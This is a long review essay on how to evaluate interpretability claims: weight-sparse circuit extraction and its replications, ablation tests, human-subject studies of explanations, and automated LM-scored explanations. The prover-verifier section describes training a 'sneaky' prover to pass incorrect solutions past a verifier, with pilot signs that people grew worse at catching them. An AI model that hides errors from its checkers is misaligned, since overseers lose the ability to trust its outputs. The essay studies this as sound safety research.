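Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, got a worse result for weight-sparse training. They trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small and extracted circuits for four standard language tasks. On two of them, ablating the circuit barely hurt the model or even improved its score. But their model was only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for the sparsest OpenAI models. They chose nodes by attribution, an estimate of each node's effect on the answer, which Gao and colleagues had found gives much larger circuits than learned switches. Ablation also can't lower a model's score much on a task it can hardly do. The result does not overturn the original finding, but it is a reason to run the necessity test on every task rather than a few good examples.

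A claim that a circuit is necessary also needs a check on what else the ablation breaks, much as amnesic probing needs random deletions for comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran this check on models that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they ablated the nodes that were in the circuits for two-rule proofs but not in those for the single rules involved. Accuracy on the two-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The damage was therefore specific to the two-rule proofs, though it was small on some tasks.

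### The bracket-counting circuit

The most convincing evidence in the OpenAI study comes from a circuit that Gao and colleagues read by hand. In Python, a flat list ends with one closing bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. The model has to decide which is right. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it does so in three steps:

1. **Detecting.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to a few channels of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
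2. **Averaging.** An attention head in layer 2 pays about equal attention to all the tokens so far. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the text, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 compares this average with a fixed threshold. If the average is above it, the model closes two brackets.

An average is an odd way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. The example below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

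| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two | one |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |

Gao and colleagues tested for both errors that the circuit implies. Stray brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it close only one. The errors varied with the activation of the channel that carries the average.

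These predictions are much stronger evidence than the size of the circuit. Pruning selects a circuit because it does well on the task's examples, so we should expect it to succeed on them. The search did not reward the circuit for failing on long lists in the same way as the full model. A wrong account of the mechanism would probably have predicted no failure, or a different one. The long-list test also used the full, unpruned model, so pruning cannot have caused the failure.

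Even so, this is one circuit, and a favourable one. Gao and colleagues read three circuits by hand, in two models, and chose them because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. Their account of that circuit covers 6 channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and leaves out 59 other components with 1,217 connections. They only partly understand the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. Other researchers don't start from a task. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights.

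The long-list attack also works on dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not specific to sparse models, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about dense models from sparse ones. But the interpretability claim still lacks a comparison, because nobody asked a second team to spend a day studying the dense model's circuit and predict the model's failures. If that team had found the same weakness, the sparse training would have added little. If it had failed, that would have been much stronger evidence for sparse training than a ratio of edges.

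### The 2026 replication

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication with newly trained models and three tasks in ordinary English. The first was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The second was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Leo arrived, Mia thanked ...", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark at the end of a sentence.

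The main result mostly held up in the replication. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes, so the problem with edges described above does not affect its result. The circuits also looked interpretable.

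The replication then tested whether the circuits described the models correctly. The first test was a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this rule, so there was no circuit to find, but pruning still produced one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes. That difference is some evidence in the method's favour, but finding a working circuit is weak evidence when the method can also find one for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Earlier work had similarly found that even networks with random weights can do well on some vision tasks if the right parts are switched off.

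Parts of the model also behaved differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head looked mainly at the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The head still worked because the nodes that pruning had kept were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node that responded positively to male names in the full model responded negatively to female names after pruning. Another node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for the full model.

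The last test was about generalisation. In the examples used for pruning on the "him" or "her" task, the two people always had different genders. Two rules then give the same answers: follow the gender of the first name, or take the opposite of the second. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The replication ran pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting pruned models had learned the second rule, since they gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

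Here the circuit fails where the full model succeeds, whereas in the bracket case both failed together on new inputs. Gao and colleagues had warned that an explanation can look plausible without reflecting the computation, citing, among others, Friedman and colleagues (2024) on simplified versions of models that do not generalise as the originals do. A circuit is one such simplified version, and testing it on examples from the task used to extract it cannot reveal this failure to generalise.

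The replication concludes that its results show a fault in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model may well contain small, faithful circuits that this algorithm misses. Gao and colleagues' own circuits may also suffer less from these faults, because the replication switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages.

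### Stricter ablation tests

The choice of ablation method matters a good deal. In the replication, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation in nearly every comparison. The replication's author adopted zero ablation because the smaller circuits looked like progress, but now suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful ones. The circuit for the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

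Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make their models look more interpretable than they are. Freezing nodes puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, which should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This argument is reasonable for nodes chosen at random but less reassuring when an optimiser chooses them, because the optimiser selects for the rare combinations that help. With many thousands of nodes to choose from, it can find sets whose ablation effects cancel out or add up to the right answer.

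Normalisation can make a few nodes appear to contribute more than they do in the full model. Before each layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Suppose that in the full model ten nodes each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the normalisation divides by 20. The result is 10/20, or 0.5. Pruning keeps two of the ten nodes and removes most of everything else, so the overall size falls to 4. The two nodes now produce 2/4, the same score that all ten produced before. Researchers can correct for this by running the full model first, recording its divisors and using them in the pruned model. The two nodes then contribute only 2/20, or 0.1.

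When the replication froze the normalisation in this way, circuits became much larger at the same loss. It is less clear whether they became more faithful. The circuits generalised better to sentences with two people of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The author had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model, so part of the difference may be due to luck.

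Researchers who split a model's weights into simpler components have suggested a different fix. They ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, or let an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A circuit passes only if the model still gives the right answer whichever of the other nodes are running. Effects that cancel for one set of frozen nodes will not cancel for the others, so the optimiser can no longer exploit them, and freezing the normalisation becomes unnecessary. The adversary has to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because it could otherwise break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

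Causal scrubbing is even stricter because it also tests the meaning that a researcher gives to each node. Gao and colleagues describe two requirements. First, if two values of a node are equivalent under the explanation, swapping them must not change the model's performance. In the bracket circuit, for instance, the depth signal from one nested list should work just as well in another. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just the average, must not change performance either.

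Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass. They tested something close to the first requirement by allowing each node only two values, "on" and "off". This worked for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They believe the loss from using averages "is not so bad", but agree that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The replication's author also thinks scrubbing is a step in the right direction but may be too strict. A circuit that describes most of a computation correctly can fail it.

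Small circuits do have the practical advantage of being easier to test thoroughly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough for a computer to test them all, while a circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. The paper proposes further training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit while keeping the behaviour and the model's general text prediction within a tolerance. It also acknowledges the risk that the result describes the retrained model and not the one people wanted to understand. Once training directly targets circuit size, a small circuit is also no longer independent evidence, for the same reason as the explanation scores in the previous section.

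### Retests of the 16-fold result

The replication left open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a better pruning method. Nobody seems to have repeated the 16-fold comparison with frozen normalisation, adversarial ablation or causal scrubbing, although OpenAI released its sparse models and their circuits.

Zhang comes closest. The study extracted circuits for 100 image classes from a dense vision transformer and from versions of it with 70% or 90% of the weights removed. It prevented normalisation from amplifying what remained after ablation, and trimmed the circuits until they all reproduced their own model's decisions equally well. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and those of the four main pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger.

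Experimental controls affected how the dense and sparse models compared. Zhang measured agreement between a circuit and its model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model when the normalisation was free to amplify, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for one of the models with 90% of the weights removed. Without the control on amplification, the comparison would have favoured the sparse model. The order of the images during extraction also mattered. On a sample of 20 classes, the circuits of another 90%-sparse model were 1.5 points larger than the dense ones when the images were shuffled, and 6.1 points larger when they were sorted by class.

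Zhang also tested circuits by restoring removed weights, which is a good check that doesn't rely on ablation alone. Removing 70% of the weights with no further training damaged some classes badly, with accuracy on American alligators falling from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights from other circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

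None of this refutes Gao and colleagues, because removing weights from a finished model differs from training with few weights. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation already organised some other way. Testing this would require a vision transformer trained with sparse weights from the start, which the study did not have.

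Better tools for dense models also challenge the 16-fold figure. Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix of a trained model by the product of two sparse matrices, and treat the intermediate values between the two as new nodes with few connections. They applied this method to all of GPT-2 small, with some retraining of the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as their own weight-sparse model (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45) with less than 1% of the training data. Its circuits were about as small as the sparse model's on two tasks, and on the other two they passed the necessity test that the sparse model's circuits had failed. At the modest sparsity they tested, much of the benefit was available without special pretraining. A fair test of sparse training should therefore apply tools like this one to the dense model.

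The contents of a circuit are even less certain than its size. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of a dense model and a 75%-sparse one trained on the same proofs. They measured overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. The overlap between the two models' ten most-used attention heads was 0.67, which looks like a common mechanism. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken ties by list order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of about 0.8 between groups of connections, but at 75% sparsity random selections of the same size overlapped almost as much. Circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of initialising a later stage of training, and the ranking by circuit size stayed the same when they varied the extraction. Stable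 sizes can support a claim that one training method gives smaller circuits than another, but an auditor who asks which parts of a model produce a behaviour needs the contents to be stable as well.

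## Evidence from studies with people

A small circuit is worth having only if it helps somebody understand the model, and the direct way to find out is to test people. Participants in such studies usually do one of four things:

- They rate how clear an explanation is, or whether a neuron seems to have a single meaning.
- They look at what activates a unit and name the concept it seems to stand for.
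- They make predictions. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the output for one input and predict what an altered version of it will produce. ExpO's user study used a variant of this task.
- They look for faults, either single wrong outputs or a flaw in the model as a whole.

Researchers have no correct answers to check participants' ratings and names against, so a participant can be confident and mistaken without anyone noticing. Predictions are better evidence because researchers can compare them with what the model does. Looking for faults is the task closest to an audit, but researchers can score it only if they already know where the faults are.

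### Rating neurons in softmax linear units

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron computes its activation independently of the other neurons in its layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete by using the activation function

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

where *x* is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons. If a feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and three others 0, the 4 passes through almost unchanged. If it gives all four neurons an input of 1, each comes out as ¼. A feature therefore keeps its strength better in a single neuron than spread over several.

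This change alone made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the activation function removed this loss in performance, and models with up to 64 layers (about 50 billion weights) then predicted text about as well as ordinary models of the same size. The comparison therefore meets the capability-matching requirement.

At each of five model sizes, some of the authors rated 60 neurons from the new model and 60 from the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages in which it was strongly active. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of neurons as interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the new ones.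 With 64 layers, the share was 33% in the ordinary model and only 42% in the new one.

With 60 neurons per model, the difference at 64 layers is about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The difference in the smaller models is much more reliable because it comes from four sizes, with 240 neurons for each kind of model. Part of it came from the normalisation, since a 16-layer model with only that step scored about halfway between the other two.

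A more serious problem is that the raters saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues found signs that the normalisation lets other features persist in weak activations. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread thinly over many neurons, but the normalisation can enlarge it again for the next layer. In a caveat added after publication, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about their measure and call it "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". Human ratings can therefore fail in the same way as automatic scores if training improves only what the raters look at.

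### What people judged in the Steerling-8B study

Madsen and colleagues ran a study of names for Steerling-8B's concepts in two phases. In the first, nine people saw lists of words typical of a concept and nothing else. The researchers ranked the words by lift:

lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word)

For example, if "goalkeeper" made up 0.2% of the words in passages labelled "football" and 0.001% of all words, its lift would be 200. The participants named each list and rated how clearly its words formed one concept. Across 100 concepts, participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%.

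In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The official labels, which a language model had written, averaged 3.98. Names that participants had written in the first phase averaged 3.50, and the labels of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them. The low scores for wrong labels show that the raters weren't approving anything plausible.

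However, the word lists came from the labelled text used to train Steerling-8B, not from the model's activations. The participants therefore judged the concept library, and their answers would have been the same if the model had never been trained. A readable concept layer needs good labels, but a unit with a good label may still have learned something other than what the label describes.

Madsen and colleagues argue that the human study also supports their alignment metric, which compares labels with the words that the model's concept vectors promote. The study shows that people can recognise concepts from word lists, but participants did not see the words that those vectors promote. A study could test the model's variables by asking people to read passages on which a concept unit is active and then predict whether it will be active on new ones. Participants could do the same task with features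 from an ordinary model, which would provide the missing comparison between the two models.

### Simulation gain

A raw prediction score can be misleading, because people may predict a model well without any explanation. In a pilot study with 42 people, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants had to choose which of two images would activate a unit more. Even the control group was right 83% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the simulation gain:

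simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A gain near zero means the explanation added little, perhaps because people already predicted well. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) allows for this possibility when it compares people and language models.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much five explanation methods improved people's predictions of a classifier's output. In forward simulation, each participant studied 16 examples of the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. The participant then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs. Without this balance, participants could have scored well by giving the correct answer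 themselves, since a good classifier usually gives it too.

The participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. LIME, which approximates a model near one input by a weighted sum, produced the clearest gain when results from forward and counterfactual simulation were combined. It raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on data about people's incomes, with a margin of error of 8.8. On film reviews, the gain was 1.0 points, with a margin of 9.6. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation but lowered it by 2.6 in forward simulation. The margins are too wide to rule out small gains from the other methods.

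Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, LIME had the highest rating, 5.4, and the largest gain of the five methods. A combination of all the methods had the second-highest rating, 5.1, but the smallest gain, 0.3 points. Participants' ratings of individual explanations also didn't predict whether their next answers would be right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is possible, but these results don't justify accepting ratings in place of a prediction test.

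A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since people can sometimes predict well from one that is partly wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a useful design for testing this. Participants learned to predict a classifier's output using heatmaps that overlapped with the truly important part of the input by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. If people do as well with the 70% heatmaps as with the 100% heatmaps, their success cannot show that an explanation is more than 70% correct.

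Comparing two training methods takes measurements with and without explanations for both models. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| New training | 74% | 80% | 6 points |

People predict the new model's outputs more accurately, although its explanations help them less. If a paper reported only how much the explanations improved accuracy, readers would conclude that the new training had made things worse. Readers who saw only the accuracies with explanations might credit the explanations with an advantage that mostly exists without them. The new model may behave more regularly, which helps people who have to anticipate its outputs but isn't evidence that its internals are easier to read.

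### Predicting what activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a prediction task to compare nine image classifiers. In each trial, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then had to say which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The examples were either photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as much as possible. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units per model, with 30 people per unit, and collected 76,000 valid answers from online workers.

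With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then, even though some were much larger or were trained on 400 million images.

One of the nine models was a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. Earlier researchers had argued that this improves feature visualisations, and the study supports them. People given visualisations did significantly better on this model than on an ordinary ResNet-50. But photographs were far more helpful than visualisations for every model tested with both. Since the advantage from adversarial training appeared only with visualisations, it is of little use to someone who has photographs.

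The score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the other models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation. As with softmax linear units, success on the strongest activations was a poor guide to the rest. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and nearly to chance with visualisations, and units that were easy in the first test did not reliably stay easy in the harder one.

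*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that participants can sometimes solve these trials without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples all show one kind of object and so does one of the two new images, people can rule that image out without working out what the unit detects. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating examples with images that carry almost no information about the feature. Anyone who still does better than 50% must be relying on something other than an understanding of the feature.

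### Noticing a model's mistakes

People can predict a simple model's output well and still overlook its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either how it weighted them or only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

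As expected, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice more closely than other participants, although most people would have made better estimates if they had. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

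The other two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore blame information overload. This is less discouraging than the first result, since a better procedure can help. But the note told participants which apartments were unusual, and an auditor often doesn't have that information.

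### Training for solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also used human participants to test training for readable text. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained language models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicts whether they are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it becomes harder to fool.

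The researchers tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Half the solutions were correct, and the contractors never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became longer and harder to follow, and the contractors who checked them became slower and less accurate. With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. This is a good result, because one might expect a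 more capable model's solutions to be harder to check. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax. Because these two models differ in capability, comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in legibility is due to the game.

For safety, it matters more whether people can catch a model that is trying to mislead them. The main study didn't test this, because its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a pilot study with ten contractors used sneaky solutions, and the contractors' accuracy on them fell in later rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game makes honest solutions easier to check but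 also produces a model that is better at hiding errors.

Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legible solutions from explanations of how a model reasons. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, even if the model reached it by a different method. The study therefore supports a claim about checking outputs, not about understanding the model that produced them.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

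Suppose that people predict one model correctly 75% of the time and another 70% of the time. To detect a difference between two true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgements. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 75% and 70%, the formula gives

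7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

judgements per group. If the accuracies were 75% and 65%, about 330 would be enough.

The formula applies to independent judgements, but answers from the same person tend to be alike because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 40 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each group needs almost 3,700 judgements, or about 92 people.

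Zimmermann and colleagues collected 2,520 judgements for each model and type of example. They planned the study to detect differences of at least 10 points, the smallest they considered practically important. So although most models did not differ significantly, they could still differ by a few points.

Units also vary, so having a thousand people judge one neuron would reveal almost nothing about the model beyond that neuron. For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the number of units separately. Adding participants also can't make up for having only one seed per training method.

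These requirements make human studies expensive and slow. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to interpret two neurons, so the study included only two. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lacked the budget to test every neuron-explanation method with people, so it tested only those that did best on an automatic score. Such a study cannot show whether people would have preferred a method that scored low.

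### How far the participants resemble auditors

The people in these studies were mostly online workers, contractors or students, but in Elhage and colleagues' study of softmax linear units, the raters were researchers who had helped develop the method. Such researchers may notice things that others miss, but they have a stake in the result. Elhage and colleagues removed the most obvious bias by hiding which model each neuron came from. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) went further and recruited 16 students with no background in this kind of research. This helps keep the authors' hopes from influencing the ratings, but the ratings may underestimate what a trained auditor would understand.

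The tasks differ from a real audit even more than the participants differ from auditors. An auditor may have days rather than 45 seconds, and might use that time to work through poorly written solutions. An advantage found under time pressure could therefore shrink in a real audit, or matter only when there is too much text to read carefully.

Faults are also much rarer in practice. Suppose that a reader correctly judges 90% of sound solutions and 90% of faulty ones. If half of the solutions are faulty, as in the prover-verifier study, 90% of the solutions the reader flags are faulty. If one in a thousand is faulty, the reader raises about 110 false alarms for each fault found, and fewer than 1% of the flagged solutions are faulty. A training method that improves accuracy on balanced examples may therefore still leave readers with far too many false alarms in practice.

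The sessions in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) came closer to an audit. In a two-hour video call, each participant learned to use a tool for browsing a classifier's features, then spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic. The researchers asked which features went with the model's mistakes and whether any were surprising. Open questions like these allow unexpected discoveries, but they have no fixed answers to score against. Researchers comparing two training methods could instead plant the same fault in a model trained with each method and measure how often people find it in a given time. Researchers have already planted faults in audits with human teams.

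## Evidence from explanations written and scored by language models

A language model can have more than a million neurons, so studying every unit with human participants is too expensive. Researchers often use language models in place of the participants. One model writes an explanation of a unit, and another uses the explanation to make predictions.

### How the procedure works

The unit can be a neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The usual procedure, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, has four steps:

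1. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record how active the unit is on each token.
2. They show a language model, the explainer, the passages on which the unit is most active. The explainer writes a short description, such as "words about legal penalties".
3. A second language model, the scorer, gets the description and some new text, but not the activations. It predicts where the unit is active.
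4. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of prediction. In simulation, the scorer predicts each token's activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the activating ones. Simulation is the most informative but takes a lot of compute, so many studies use the other two.

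### A vague description that passes

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 10 on passages about penalty kicks and 2 on passages about fines and prison sentences. The explainer receives only the ten passages with the highest activations and outputs "sport". The table shows what that description predicts for 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

| Passages about | Number | Activation | Prediction from "sport" |
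|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 10 | 10 | active |
| Fines and prison sentences | 30 | 2 | inactive |
| Other sport | 60 | 0 | active |
| Anything else | 900 | 0 | inactive |

A small detection test mixes the ten passages that activate the neuron most strongly with ten random passages on which it is inactive. Slightly more than half the time, none of the random passages will be about sport, and the description will score 20 out of 20. Over all 1,000 passages, the description predicts activity on 70 and is right about only 10 of them. It also misses 30 of the 40 passages on which the neuron is active. Its accuracy is 91%, lower than the 96% a scorer would get by always answering "inactive".

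Simulation over the full range exposes the problem, because the correlation between the predictions and the activations is only about 0.33. If the explainer writes "penalty kicks" instead, the correlation rises to about 0.95, even though that description covers none of the passages about the law. Correlation depends mostly on the largest activations, so a neuron can have a second, unrelated meaning in its weak activations and still get an excellent score. Elhage and colleagues found the same weakness in their own ratings of softmax linear units.

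### Meanings that change with the dataset

Testing the full range of activations does not help if the text is too narrow. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. People read the sentences in this study, but a language model that writes explanations starts from the same kind of evidence.

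Neuron 221 seemed easy to understand from any single dataset, but the sentences that activated it most strongly followed a different pattern in each. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most strongly or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were real. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. A description based on one dataset could therefore do well on new text from that dataset and fail on text from elsewhere.

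Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which combine all the neurons in random proportions. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences from these directions. This seems to happen because BERT places similar sentences near one another and each dataset occupies its own region of the representation. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and so resemble one another. If random directions look as meaningful as neurons, finding a pattern is poor evidence that training gave a neuron a meaning.

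The study's "neurons" are the entries in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. Most recent work examines neurons inside the layers, and the result may not hold for those neurons. The advice to test every description on several datasets still applies.

### High scores from random networks

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders that were partly random. Heap and colleagues instead trained the autoencoders normally and randomised the language models under study. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made several controls, including the model before any training and versions whose trained weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A Llama model with 70 billion weights then wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder.

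In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test can give bad scores, since its results were near chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. Trained and random models were easier to tell apart at smaller sizes, so the problem is worst in the large models that people most want to explain. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between the two.

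Random networks score well because they keep different words apart without having learned anything. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on the word "goal", and the description "the word *goal*" will be correct. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring how widely each one spreads its activation over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

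*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature's entropy is 0 if it responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

A high score therefore shows that a description is accurate, but the feature it describes may be trivial. If a training method pushed units towards responding to single words, explanation scores would rise without the model becoming easier to understand in any way that matters. Reporting entropy along with the score would reveal this. Entropy alone is not useful, though, because the noise control had consistently high entropy and its features were meaningless.

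### Explaining single weights

The most thorough use of automated explanations to compare training methods is a July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. They asked whether a language model could explain individual weights in weight-sparse transformers. For each weight in their sample, they did the following:

1. They set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every token.
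2. They gave a language model the passages that accounted for 90% of the total change. It wrote about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule was that the token is "import" or "from".
3. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule held, and then only where it did not.

Let *L*₀ be the original model's loss, *L*₋ the loss without the weight and *L*ᵣ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. Then

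recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀)

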